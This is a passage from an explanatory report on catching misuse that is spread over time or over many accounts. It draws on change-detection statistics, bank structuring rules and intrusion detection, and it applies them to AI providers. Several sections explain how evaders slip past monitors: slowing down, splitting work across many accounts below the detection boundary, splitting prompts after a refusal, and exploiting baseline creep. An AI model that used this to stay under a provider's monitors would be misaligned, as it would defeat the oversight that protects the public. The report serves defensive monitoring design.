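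All these results depend on the monitor keeping its total, which for CUSUM is only one number per account. Suppose a provider sets the threshold at 13.8, for one false alarm per million account-days, and deletes the totals every night. The alarm then requires 22 flags in a single day from an account that averages only two a day during misuse. With weekly deletion, it requires about 31 flags in a week from an account that averages 14, which happens in fewer than one week in 10,000. With no deletion, the same account reaches the threshold in about 36 days. Deletion also limits later linking, because a provider that discovers in June that four accounts belong together can add up their evidence from April only if it kept that evidence.

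### When nobody knows which accounts are involved

Often a provider has no list of linked accounts, only a large population in which a few may be slightly worse than normal. Adding up everyone's flags also adds up the noise from every account, and looking for the single worst account fails if none is bad enough to stand out. Higher criticism is a statistical method for cases where neither approach works.

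The idea goes back to a story that the statistician John Tukey told a class in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 come out significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested testing the number of significant results, to see whether there are too many for chance. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended this from the 5% level to all levels. For a population of *N* accounts, the method works as follows:

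1. Give each account a *p*-value, the probability that an innocent account would draw at least as many flags.
2. Sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest, and call the *i*-th one *p*₍ᵢ₎.
3. For each *i*, compare the share of accounts at or below that value, *i/N*, with the share that chance would produce, which is *p*₍ᵢ₎ itself. Divide the difference by its standard deviation, √(*p*₍ᵢ₎(1 − *p*₍ᵢ₎)/*N*).
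4. Take the largest result, usually over the smaller half of the *p*-values. If it is too large for chance, something is going on in the population.

The alarm threshold for the higher criticism score hardly depends on the number of tests, *N*. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) reports simulations in which a threshold of about 4 gave a 1% false-alarm rate for anything from 1,000 to 125,000 tests. These simulations used a version of the score that ignores *p*-values below 1/*N*, because the smallest *p*-values make the original score erratic.

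In their 2004 paper, Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores, 1,000 of which were raised by about two standard deviations. If each score belonged to an account and the raised ones to members of a campaign, a typical member would not stand out, because more than 20,000 innocent accounts would score that high by chance. The campaign is easier to detect among higher scores. About 23 innocent accounts, give or take five, would score above 4.08 standard deviations, and so would about 21 campaign members. The total of 44 is more than four standard deviations above the 23 expected by chance. In repeated simulations, the higher criticism scores with and without the weak signals were clearly different.

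### The detection boundary

Donoho and Jin's theory, which builds on work by Yuri Ingster, also shows when detection is impossible. Let the number of campaign accounts be *N*^(1−β), so that a larger β means a rarer campaign, and let each member's score be raised by √(2*r* ln *N*) standard deviations, so that a larger *r* means a stronger signal. For large *N*, detection is possible if *r* is greater than

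- β − 1/2, when β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between 3/4 and 1

Below this boundary, every method fails. Whatever cut-off the monitor chooses, the campaign adds too few accounts above it to stand out from the chance variation in the number of innocent accounts above it. As *N* grows, the sum of the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss approaches 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

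In a population of a million accounts, β = 1/2 means 1,000 campaign accounts and β = 3/4 means about 32. With fewer than 32, checking only the highest score works about as well as higher criticism. Between 32 and 1,000, higher criticism can find campaigns that checking only the highest score would miss, and it doesn't require knowing the campaign's size or strength.

*Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (Chan, 2015) connects this boundary to detection delay. In our notation, the minimum wait is *T* = 2ρ*b* ln *N*/*d*², where ρ is the boundary value of *r* and *d* is now the excess on each account. The table applies this formula to a campaign that produces a total of four extra flags a day, hidden among a million accounts that each produce one false flag a day.

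| Campaign accounts | Extra flags per account per day | Wait if the monitor knows the accounts and pools them (*z* = 4) | Theoretical minimum if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 4 days | about 13 days |
| 10 | 0.4 | 10 days | about 60 days |
| 100 | 0.04 | 100 days | about 8 years |

The last column is a limit for very large populations, and a real monitor would take longer. It still shows that sophisticated statistics are a poor substitute for linking accounts once a campaign divides a fixed amount of work among many of them. The boundary applies only when the monitor has just each account's flag count. Other kinds of evidence, such as what the accounts asked for or how they paid, can make the campaign detectable again.

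If adding accounts also adds misuse, the defender can detect it sooner. Chan simulated 10,000 data streams in which each affected stream rose by one standard deviation. With 100 streams affected, detection took an average of 13.9 steps with a rule based on the strongest single stream and 4.5 with a rule that pooled suitably weighted scores. With only one stream affected, the single-stream rule was faster, at 32.7 steps against 37.7.

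Flag counts complicate the theory because they are often small. Arias-Castro and Wang (2015), in *The Sparse Poisson Means Model*, found that the same boundary holds for counts if the expected count per account is well above ln *N*, which is about 14 for a million accounts. At one false flag a day, meeting that condition takes well over two weeks, so the 13 days in the table's first row is an especially rough estimate. When expected counts are much smaller than ln *N*, a different boundary applies, and testing each account with a Bonferroni correction detects rare campaigns as well as any more elaborate method.

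### Knowing that a campaign exists and knowing who is in it

In the simulation with a million scores, higher criticism detected the campaign but would have been a poor basis for deciding which accounts to ban. Of the 44 accounts above the cut-off, 23 were innocent and only 21 were among the campaign's 1,000 members.

Identifying a campaign's members takes a stronger signal than detecting that the campaign exists. To catch half of them, a monitor has to set its cut-off at the average member's score. About *N*^(1−*r*) innocent accounts will also exceed that cut-off, so most of the accounts it picks will belong to the campaign only if *r* is greater than β. Suppose there are 100 campaign accounts among a million, each with one extra flag every two days on top of one false flag a day. The theoretical minimum for detecting that the campaign exists is about 18 days. Picking out half its members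 takes about 74 days, and about nine innocent accounts will be picked along with them.

In *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection*, Gong, Kipnis and Xie (2024) run a test such as CUSUM on each stream and apply higher criticism to the resulting *p*-values to detect whether any streams have changed. After an alarm, a separate step lists as suspects every stream whose *p*-value is at or below the one that gave the highest higher-criticism score. For weak signals, this list will contain many innocent accounts and miss most of the guilty ones, so it is better used to decide where to look for links than to decide whom to suspend.

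The alarm can also go off when there is no campaign. Higher criticism detects *p*-values that don't look like those of an innocent population, but a software update that makes the classifier flag more often could also produce them, as could a mistake in calculating the *p*-values. For example, if a million innocent accounts average 30 flags a month each, about 93 of them will exceed the mean by at least 4.08 standard deviations, because real counts have a longer upper tail than the bell curve. The bell curve predicts only 23, so a monitor that used it to calculate *p*-values would falsely report a campaign.

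## What have banks learned from customers who split transactions?

Banks have mainly learned that a fixed reporting limit catches few criminals by itself, but that people who try to stay under it often leave a recognisable pattern. Restaurants and shops depositing money they earned legally can produce the same pattern, and the US government seized millions of dollars from such businesses before Congress restricted such seizures.

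### The $10,000 report

American banks, casinos and money-transfer businesses must file a currency transaction report when someone pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and identifies the person who handled the cash and anyone they were acting for. This is a frequency-based trigger that doesn't require anyone to judge whether the cash is suspicious. Its unit is a person, its window is a business day and its threshold is $10,000.

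The Treasury set the threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office, the equivalent figure in 2023 would have been about $72,880. Inflation has therefore made the trigger about seven times stricter, and it now covers a good deal of ordinary trade.

The $10,000 reporting threshold still stands but may soon rise. In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director to raise it (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September, the Treasury was still only considering an increase (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) describes a Senate bill that would set the threshold at $30,000. Near the Mexican border, however, FinCEN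 has lowered the threshold for some money-transfer businesses in Texas and New Mexico, which must report cash transactions from $1,000 up (Blankenship, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, 2026).

### Adding up the pieces

A customer with $18,000 can try to avoid the report by making two deposits of $9,000. In 1987 the Treasury responded by requiring institutions to add such transactions together. The rule, in eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, treats all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution. Several cash transactions count as one if the institution knows they are by or for the same person and either the cash in or the cash out totals more than $10,000 in one business day.

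Whether transactions must be added together depends largely on who "knows" about them. FinCEN once considered a case in which a customer took cash to two agents of the same money-transfer company on one day, to wire to the same recipient. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both. The company's knowledge counts under the rule, so it has to add the two amounts. Like each agent, a stateless monitor would miss the connection, which a stateful monitor could find using records like the company's.

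Banks disagree about how much information they must collect on the people who handle cash. Some that GAO interviewed recorded who was handling the cash in every transaction, while one large bank did so only from $500 up. Three other large banks did not collect this information below $10,000. If a courier who is not a customer pays $6,000 into each of two people's accounts, one of these three banks may be unable to tell that the same person made both deposits. To link such deposits more reliably, the bank would have to collect personal details from a great many people whose transactions never lead to a report.

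Combining too many transactions in one report also causes problems. One bank described reports that named more than 750 parties, and investigators told GAO that large combined reports can mix unrelated transactions and make the money harder to trace. Law enforcement accessed 52% of the reports with more than 50 parties in fiscal 2023, compared with 2.3% of all reports, though a report with hundreds of names will match more searches whether or not it is useful. GAO recommended that FinCEN simplify the aggregation rules. FinCEN agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

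### Making evasion a crime

Even perfect aggregation leaves a gap, because the total resets to zero each business day. Someone who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday never triggers a report. Congress dealt with this in 1986 by making the evasion an offence. Section 5324 of Title 31 of the US Code forbids structuring, which means arranging transactions to avoid the reporting requirement. The offence isn't limited to transactions made on a single day, and it applies even if the money is lawful.

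The law was less clear about what a defendant had to know. Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who owed money to a Nevada casino, bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each at several banks. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, because the statute punished only people who broke it "willfully". Congress removed that requirement for section 5324 offenses later that year.

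TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, describes what the government has had to prove since then. It must show that the person split the transactions, knew that banks report cash transactions over $10,000, and intended to avoid the report. A run of $9,000 deposits is evidence of splitting but weak evidence of knowledge or intent, because a shop that takes in about $9,000 a day would produce the same run.

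### Reports based on judgement

In 1992 Congress authorised the Treasury to require suspicious activity reports as well. Banks file them when they suspect that a transaction involves a crime or an attempt to avoid the currency report. These reports have minimum amounts too, commonly $2,000 or $5,000, but a large sum alone does not require one. Bank staff have to judge the transaction suspicious and write a narrative explaining why.

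The two reports work better together than alone. Law-enforcement officials told GAO that criminals know about the $10,000 limit and change their behaviour to avoid it, which makes them more likely to appear in a suspicious activity report. From 2019 to 2023, financial institutions recorded more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring a year. Avoiding the limit also takes more work. A launderer with $90,000 needs ten deposits of $9,000, or thirty of $3,000 to stay well below the limit.

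This benefit doesn't require the limit to be secret. It does require avoidance to look different from ordinary business, and often it doesn't.

### Windows, profiles and graphs

Fraud-monitoring software can close part of the one-day gap by totaling deposits over several time windows at once. If a customer deposits $9,000 every working day, the daily total never passes $10,000, but the weekly total is $45,000 and the four-week total is $180,000. Limits of $30,000 a week and $100,000 a month would both flag this customer, but they would also flag honest businesses that take in a lot of cash, such as a busy restaurant.

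To tell the two apart, a bank can build a profile of what it expects from each customer, based on their line of business, their past activity and the activity of similar customers. Deposits of $9,000 a day are normal for the restaurant but very strange for a student whose account usually receives $1,500 a month. Because the profile relies partly on past activity, a patient customer can try to shift it. It is also weak for new customers, who have no history.

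Profiles still describe each customer separately. Suppose twelve people each deposit $8,000 in cash into their own accounts and then transfer it to the same company. No single deposit is reportable, and each might pass as the proceeds from selling a used car. A graph represents accounts as points and joins two of them with a line when they share an owner, a device, an address or a counterparty (someone they pay or receive money from). The bank can follow the lines to the company and see that the twelve accounts took in $96,000 in cash.

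Innocent people share things too. A married couple may use one tablet, an accountant may log in for fifty clients, and much of a city may pay the same electricity company. A million accounts make about 500 billion possible pairs, so if one innocent pair in a million shares a device, the graph will contain 500,000 false links. Requiring a second link that is equally rare and independent of the first would leave fewer than one false pair on average. Real links aren't independent, since a couple who share a tablet probably also share a landlord. Even so, two kinds of link are better evidence than one, and a rare counterparty is much better evidence than a common one.

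Linking accounts through their owners depends on someone recording who the owners are. A US government database of company owners was supposed to help, but according to GAO, a March 2025 FinCEN rule exempted about 99% of the entities that previously had to report. Banks still have to identify the people behind their business customers, but an existing exemption lets them skip repeating this each time the same business opens another account. A proposal described in Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) would make that exemption permanent. This seems reasonable because the bank can link the new account to the old one through the business, although its record of the owners could be out of date if the business has changed hands.

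A bank's graph also stops at the edge of its own records, unless banks pool what they know, which raises privacy problems.

### Most reports go unused

Financial institutions filed about 167 million currency transaction reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. GAO found that law-enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal over that decade. Some agencies also copy the reports into their own systems. When GAO included those systems, it found that agencies accessed under 3% of the decade's reports during fiscal 2023. Access is a rough measure of use, because a user can download thousands of reports without reading them, or read a summary on screen without leaving a record.

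Few cases start with one of these reports. The criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), one of the few agencies that track this, opened about 35 cases a year from them between 2020 and 2022. Institutions filed about 18 million reports a year in that period, so the IRS opened roughly one case for every half a million reports.

The other reports still have some value. Investigators mostly search them as a database once they already suspect someone, and 91% of agencies in GAO's survey called them important to investigations or prosecutions. According to the IRS, nearly 67% of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with currency transaction reports on file, and 11.7% began with a report of some kind from a financial institution. The 67% figure doesn't show that the reports helped, however, and anyone who runs a cash business will have them on file.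 In GAO's survey, about 64% of agencies said they could have worked just as efficiently from suspicious activity reports.

If the threshold had kept up with inflation, institutions would have filed at least 90% fewer currency transaction reports every year since 2014. Given the survey answers, investigators would probably have lost some of the reports' value, but much less than 90% of it.

Suspicious activity reports are more useful but take much longer to prepare. America's Credit Unions (2025) complained that writing the narratives is extremely time-consuming and that law enforcement gives little feedback on whether the reports are useful. The trade group wants lighter rules, but its point about feedback is important regardless, because a bank that never learns which of its reports proved useful cannot measure its false positive rate or tell whether a new rule improved it. Two lawmakers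 who also want to reduce the burden put the cost of complying with the whole law behind these reports at $59 billion a year, in a letter that Orrick (2026) summarised. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that FinCEN now accepts, in a 2026 rule proposal, that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction.

### Seizing lawful money

An unread report does little harm to the person it describes. Investigators did much more harm when they treated the pattern of deposits as enough reason to take people's money. Under civil forfeiture, the government can take property linked to an offence without convicting or even charging the owner.

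TIGTA auditors took a random sample of 306 from 431 IRS investigations in fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which structuring was the main ground for a civil seizure. They removed five that did not meet their criteria, then used warrant applications, interview records and court papers to find out where the money had come from. In 23 cases they could not tell. Of the other 278, 26 (9%) involved an illegal source or some other illegal activity, and 252 (91%) involved lawful money. The IRS established tax violations in 21 of those 252. In the remaining 231 cases, the owners lost $17.1 million.

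The seizures were based mainly on patterns of transactions. Auditors obtained warrant applications or similar documents for 235 investigations. These documents listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 in 89% of the investigations and transactions on consecutive days in 86%. But in 29% they also listed transactions above $10,000, which is unusual for someone trying to avoid a report. Investigators had considered an interview with the owner before the seizure in only six of the 235 investigations, so the judges who approved the warrants rarely saw the owner's explanation.

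Some owners had good explanations, such as an insurance policy that restricted how much cash they could handle at a time. Others said that a friend or someone at the bank had told them to keep deposits under $10,000. TIGTA counted 54 investigations in which the owner gave a reasonable explanation that investigators could have checked, such as the insurance policy. In 43 of them, it found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanation.

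TIGTA had interview records for 229 investigations, and in 141 of them the owner both knew about the form and admitted staying under the limit on purpose, so the 91% figure is not the false positive rate for detecting structuring. The pattern was fairly good at finding people who avoided the report, but very poor at finding the drug dealers and fraudsters the report is meant to catch. The sample also doesn't represent everyone who structures transactions, since investigators chose which cases to pursue and some prosecutors favoured quick seizures followed by a settlement.

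The IRS objected, correctly, that the law does not require the money to have an illegal source, which had been true since 1986. But the agency's manual described the purpose of forfeiture as disrupting criminal enterprises. Police forces and other agencies that helped could receive up to 80% of the forfeited money, which gave them an incentive to support seizures whether or not they served that purpose. By September 2015, state and local agencies had been allotted $24.6 million of the $57.5 million forfeited from seizures in the previous four fiscal years.

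In October 2014 the IRS said it would stop seizing lawful money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 the next year. Money Laundering News (2017) reported that the RESPECT Act, a bill to write such a limit into law, returned to Congress in April 2017. Congress adopted the limit in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize structured money only if it came from an illegal source or was structured to hide another crime, and owners can get a prompt court hearing. Structuring lawful money is still an offence.

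Like banks, AI providers could wrongly treat splitting as proof of bad intent. A security researcher whose legitimate request is refused may reword it or break it into parts, much as a shopkeeper may keep deposits under $10,000 to avoid paperwork. That is a reason for a provider to look at what the researcher is doing, or ask, before closing the account.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The aggregation rule transfers best from banking to AI. A bank has to combine information from its branches, and an AI provider can likewise combine evidence from a user's separate sessions if it has kept the records.

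Adding up the evidence is much harder for an AI provider than for a bank. Two deposits of $6,000 always make $12,000, whoever makes them, but requests to a language model have no common unit. Twenty alarming questions about poisons may come from a nursing student revising, while pieces of code that draw no flags may combine into a tool for stealing passwords. The provider has to work out what the pieces would do together, which a bank doesn't need to do to apply the $10,000 rule.

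Banks also know much more than AI providers about who their customers are. They must verify a new customer's identity, so a launderer who wants twelve accounts needs twelve people willing to show identification, or good forgeries. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The contrast is weaker for couriers who aren't customers of the bank, and for large companies that buy AI services under contract, because the provider knows who those companies are. But for ordinary accounts, a rule that adds up activity by person is of limited use if the provider can't tell how many people are behind the accounts.

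The law also gives banks more help than it gives AI companies. Structuring is itself a crime, and FinCEN collects reports from every bank in one database, where an investigator can search for a name across all of them. Splitting up prompts is at most a breach of the provider's terms unless the purpose is criminal, and AI companies mostly rely on occasional tips from one another.

Finally, a bank can usually let a suspicious transaction go ahead and report it afterward, because the money can be traced and a court may be able to recover it. But a provider can't take back an answer. By the time Anthropic banned the weapons developers in Yemen, they already had simulation tools that ran without Claude. Providers therefore have to act earlier than banks, often on evidence no more conclusive than a series of $9,000 deposits.

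## How do network defenders detect slow and distributed intrusions?

Network defenders detect slow and distributed intrusions mainly by looking for evidence that doesn't depend on the intruder's speed, such as failed connections, and by checking whether a whole site looks abnormal before working out which machines are responsible. Both methods did well on real traffic from research laboratories, but recent detectors for longer and more complicated intrusions still raise a great many false alarms. Like AI providers and unlike banks, defenders rarely know who they are dealing with and can't take back what an intruder has obtained.

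### Counting connections in a short window

An intruder often starts with a port scan, which means trying many addresses at a site to find servers that might be vulnerable. The first detectors counted connections. One of them, the Network Security Monitor, flagged any outside address that connected to more than 15 machines within a set time. The 2004 version of Snort, an open-source detector, used a threshold of five machines in 60 seconds. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, pointed out that a scanner who knows the time window can evade such a rule by slowing down. Even at four addresses a minute, a scanner can try more than 5,000 a day.

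A longer window catches slower scans but also flags more innocent machines. A search engine's crawler, for example, may visit every web server at a site in a day. Bro, another open-source detector, reduced this problem by counting only failed connections for common services such as the web. But it still relied on a threshold, which the laboratories in the 2004 study set at 20 machines, so a scanner that tried 19 escaped. Bro is now called Zeek, and it still flags a source only after enough incomplete connections, according to *immUNITY* (2026), which used it to label attacks in internet backbone traffic.

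### Remembering the unusual events

In 2000, Staniford, Hoagland and McAlerney described Spice, a detector that keeps unusual events for longer than ordinary ones. It uses past traffic to estimate the probability of each packet's combination of addresses and ports, and gives improbable packets a high score. A visit to the site's main web server scores close to zero, so the detector can soon discard it. A packet sent to a port that nobody uses scores high and stays in memory for days or weeks.

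This saves a great deal of storage. If a site receives ten million packets a day and keeps only the strangest 0.1%, it stores 300,000 records in a month, equal to 3% of one day's traffic.

Spice then groups the events it has kept using simulated annealing, a search method that tries random changes to the grouping and mostly keeps the ones that improve it. Related events can end up in one group even if they came days apart from different addresses, so the design addresses both slow and distributed scans. Jung and colleagues objected that Spice needs a lot of processing and is much more complex than their own method. Unusual events also aren't always hostile, since a legitimate user may connect to a seldom-used machine.

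### Counting failures, at any speed

Jung and colleagues looked for more informative evidence about each visitor. A scanner has to guess where the servers are, while most legitimate visitors already know. At the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, only about 4.4% of the site's addresses were in use, so most guesses failed. When the researchers set aside the known attackers, nearly all the remaining outside machines either connected successfully every time or failed every time.

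Threshold Random Walk, a method for detecting scanners, applies Wald's sequential test to whether a machine's first connection to each new address succeeds. Its designers assumed that a legitimate visitor succeeds 80% of the time and a scanner 20%. Each failure then multiplies the odds that the visitor is a scanner by four (0.8/0.2), and each success divides them by four. With targets of 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the alarm sounds once the odds have grown by a factor of at least 99. Three failures in a row multiply the odds by 64 and four multiply them by 256, so four trigger the alarm, whether they take a second or a day. If one connection succeeds along the way, the alarm takes five failures.

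The researchers tested the method on 24 hours of traffic from the Berkeley laboratory and from a much smaller institute nearby. The table gives the results for the laboratory.

| | Threshold Random Walk | Bro | Snort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of scanners caught | 96% | 15% | 13% |
| Share of flagged machines that were scanners | 96% | 100% | 62% |
| Average number of machines contacted before the flag | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

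The first row is biased in favour of the new method. The traffic was unlabelled, so the researchers counted as scanners the 121 machines that Bro had flagged and another 692 whose connections had mostly failed. Their own method also relies on failed connections, and they admitted that the argument was nearly circular. The comparison on Bro's 121 scanners is more convincing. Threshold Random Walk detected all of them, after four contacts on average, while Snort detected 63.

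The method wrongly flagged 30 of 2,811 legitimate machines, about 1%, and 29 of the 30 were web crawlers or proxies (machines that pass on other people's traffic). This error rate would be higher on a network where servers are often switched off. If only 60% of legitimate visitors' connection attempts succeeded, each failure would only double the odds that a visitor was hostile, and raising an alarm would take seven failures in a row.

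The better detection method flagged nearly 14,000 machines in one day, most of them probably infected with worms (programs that spread by themselves). The laboratory's blocking system couldn't handle thousands of new blocks a day.

A scanner can still avoid detection by mixing in connections that succeed or by spreading the scan across many machines. The test needs at least four observations, so it can't classify a machine that tries only three addresses. The researchers left distributed scans to future work.

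### Watching the whole site first

By 2008, attackers were already dividing password guessing among many machines. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) described one server that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses. Software that blocks an address after several failures would block few of these addresses, because most made too few attempts.

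Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, developed a detector for this kind of attack on SSH, a common system for logging in to a computer remotely. They used records from the Berkeley laboratory from January 2005 to December 2012, which covered 2,243 servers and 4,364 users. After removing attackers who guessed so fast that a simple limit would catch them, they looked for the rest as follows:

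1. Divide the site's login attempts into blocks of 100 and count the failures in each. Legitimate users fail about seven times per block.
2. Feed the counts into a CUSUM. Each block adds its failures minus 12 to the running total, and a total above 20 raises an alarm.
3. Remove the machine with the most failures and check whether the alarm remains. If it doesn't, a single machine was responsible. This disposed of about three-quarters of the alarms.
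4. Set aside users who have logged in successfully from the same machine before, including those who have now mistyped their username by one character.
5. Among the remaining machines, look for groups that tried the same servers or the same usernames.

The detector uses the first three steps to establish that a distributed attack is under way before it identifies who took part. Blocks of 100 attempts work better than one-hour blocks because two failures out of four on a quiet night are much weaker evidence of an attack than 25 out of 50.

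Innocent login failures cluster because someone who has forgotten a password fails repeatedly. The variance of the counts was almost three times what independent mistakes would produce, and the researchers allowed for this when they set the threshold. An attack that raised failures from seven to 17 per block would trigger an alarm after about five blocks, or one day. Their model predicted one false alarm in 3,720 blocks, or about one every two years (the paper's figure of two a year appears to be a slip). On data cleaned of attacks, the detector produced 12 false alarms in eight years, so real users were somewhat less predictable than those in the model.

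On the full data, the detector raised 99 alarms for distributed attacks, and nine were false. The other 90 belonged to 35 campaigns involving 9,306 machines, and the procedure included only 37 innocent ones. Attackers broke in during two of the campaigns, and the laboratory had apparently never noticed the first break-in. These figures depend partly on human judgement, because the researchers did the final grouping by hand and generally treated a machine as hostile if none of its logins succeeded.

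All 35 campaigns would have escaped a rule that each server applied separately to each outside machine, because attackers made only about two guesses per server per hour. A rule that added up each machine's failures across the whole site would have caught most of them. Javed and Paxson name three campaigns that no single-source rule would have caught, and their table marks a fourth as equally stealthy. In one of the three, 1,734 machines guessed passwords on five servers over about a month, at under six attempts an hour each. Combining the servers' records would therefore have been enough to catch most campaigns, and only three or four required detecting the attack before identifying the machines involved.

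Those few cases may matter most. In another of the three, 88 machines tried six usernames, all valid at the laboratory, and the researchers did not find the attack at any of the four other sites they checked. It was probably aimed at the laboratory specifically.

The detector would usually miss an attacker who kept extra failures below about 9% of the site's logins, which at this laboratory would allow some 16,000 guesses a year. That is under four per user, so an attack has to be very slow to escape detection.

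### What AI providers can borrow

Threshold Random Walk suggests that a provider should look for individually informative events rather than a high rate of mildly suspicious ones. For instance, a deliberate attempt to get around a model's safeguards is probably better evidence of misuse than a burst of questions about chemistry, and it is equally good evidence if the next attempt comes a month later.

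Unavoidable signals are harder to find for misuse than for network scanning. Someone scanning a network makes failed connection attempts because they don't know the network. Someone who splits up a harmful task may know which pieces to ask for, and each request may succeed. The useful signal might then be a combination of pieces that few legitimate projects need, and detecting it requires a monitor that can identify what the pieces are for.

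Javed and Paxson's work suggests that defenders should first look for a change in the total, then use different evidence to decide which accounts caused it. They detected attacks from the number of failed logins, but identified the attackers from past logins and shared targets. An AI provider could likewise notice a rise in a certain kind of request, then use the content and timing of the requests to find the accounts behind it.

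This worked at the laboratory partly because it was small. Fifty extra failures a day are obvious among 500 logins. Among 50,000 logins, they add only 0.1 failures to each block of 100, and detection would take roughly 100 days instead of one. Ordinary drift in users' error rates could easily hide a change that small. A large AI service would have to watch narrower totals, such as requests about one dangerous technique, and know in advance which ones to watch.

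### Longer intrusions

Port scans and password guessing are only the first steps of an intrusion. An attacker who gets in may then steal more passwords, move to other machines and copy data, and these steps look quite different from one another. *SherAgent* (2026) analysed 596 alerts from a working security centre and found that most attacks ended within four hours, while some lasted over a day and the longest about a month. A monitor with a one-day memory would cover most of these attacks, but the sample leaves out attacks that never caused an alert, and slow attacks are probably overrepresented among them.

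*DeepChronos* (Burkow, Agiollo and colleagues, 2026) handles long gaps between the steps of an attack by tracking stages instead of individual events. A neural network assesses whether each network connection looks malicious, and logical rules determine which stage of an attack it could belong to. Data theft, for example, is plausible only after the detector has recorded a break-in. The detector stores only whether it has found each stage, and it raises an alarm when several stages fit together. This takes little memory and allows weak early evidence to count days later. However, missing an early stage can make later ones harder to recognise, and the researchers assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector.

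The most informative recent test is *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It tried five detectors on logs from corporate customers of two security services, covering about 5,000 Windows users and 10,000 Linux users. All five detectors build a provenance graph, a map of which programs started other programs, opened files or contacted internet addresses. They learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it.

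In one case, an intruder got in before monitoring began and stole information over a long period. The detectors were trained on four days of logs, which already included some of the theft, and then had to detect it on another day.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nodlink | 95% | 12.7% |
| Flash | 25% | 29.6% |
| Magic | 19% | 34.8% |
| Kairos | 12.5% | 25.7% |
| Orthrus | 0% | 0.08% |

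Flash, Magic and Kairos flagged legitimate activity more often than the theft. Nodlink did much better, because the theft was still rare enough to look abnormal despite being in the training data. Even so, it flagged about 11 malicious processes (running programs) and 1,543 innocent ones, so under 1% of its flags were right. The test also covered only one day of the intrusion, so it is weak evidence about whether a detector could connect events months apart.

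False alarms were also common without an attack. On a computer whose user did something new every day, three of the five detectors had false positive rates above 23%. Xiao and colleagues reduced Nodlink's rate from about 25% to 10% by grouping similar processes and dismissing the kinds that occurred often. An analyst could then check one process per group, which cut the work by two-thirds. They left open how to avoid dismissing real attacks too, which is a serious problem when an attacker runs the same program many times.

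Human analysts already have too much to check. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or between two and 13 a day, were true attacks. In another 49% of alerts, the rule had correctly matched the activity it was written to find, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. A more accurate classifier wouldn't remove these alerts unless it also had information about the reason.

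### Do results on old benchmarks transfer?

Many published detectors do far better than the five in the company tests, but they were tested on easier public datasets. DeepChronos improved on purely neural detectors by up to 11.3% on a standard accuracy score. One of its two datasets, from the US defence research agency DARPA, dates from 2000. Researchers commonly test provenance detectors on a later DARPA collection, recorded during staged attacks on computers whose users did fairly simple things. For over 96% of programs in that collection, less than a fifth of the log entries were new to the detector. On a real company computer, this was true of about 65% of programs, and roughly 20% did only things the detector had never seen before.

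*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that on four of the public datasets, a plain list of the program names and file locations in the training data matched or beat the learned detectors on the main measures. A high score on those datasets may show only that the attackers used programs with unfamiliar names.

The objection applies less to the two Berkeley studies, which used a working site's traffic and looked for behavior that attackers found hard to avoid, such as guessing wrong. But real traffic rarely comes with reliable labels, as the circular argument in the 2004 study shows, and companies can seldom publish it. Staged datasets are still useful for checking whether a detector can find a known attack at all.

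*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports results from live use. Customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of the system's alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct. Microsoft's own experts reviewed 1,764 alerts and found that 83.7% had recovered a stage of an attack missing from the original alerts. These results are much better than Nodlink's, but the system had an easier task because it investigates incidents that other tools have already flagged, and real attacks are far more common among these than in ordinary traffic. Its precision also doesn't measure how many intrusions were never flagged as incidents.

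## What happens when the baseline shifts little by little?

When a baseline shifts little by little, a monitor can come to accept activity it would once have flagged. An adversary can cause this baseline creep on purpose, but it can also happen when honest users change their habits, or when a company raises its thresholds because its reviewers can't keep up. Most defences make the monitor slower to accept change, which causes more false alarms about honest users.

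### Why monitors relearn what is normal

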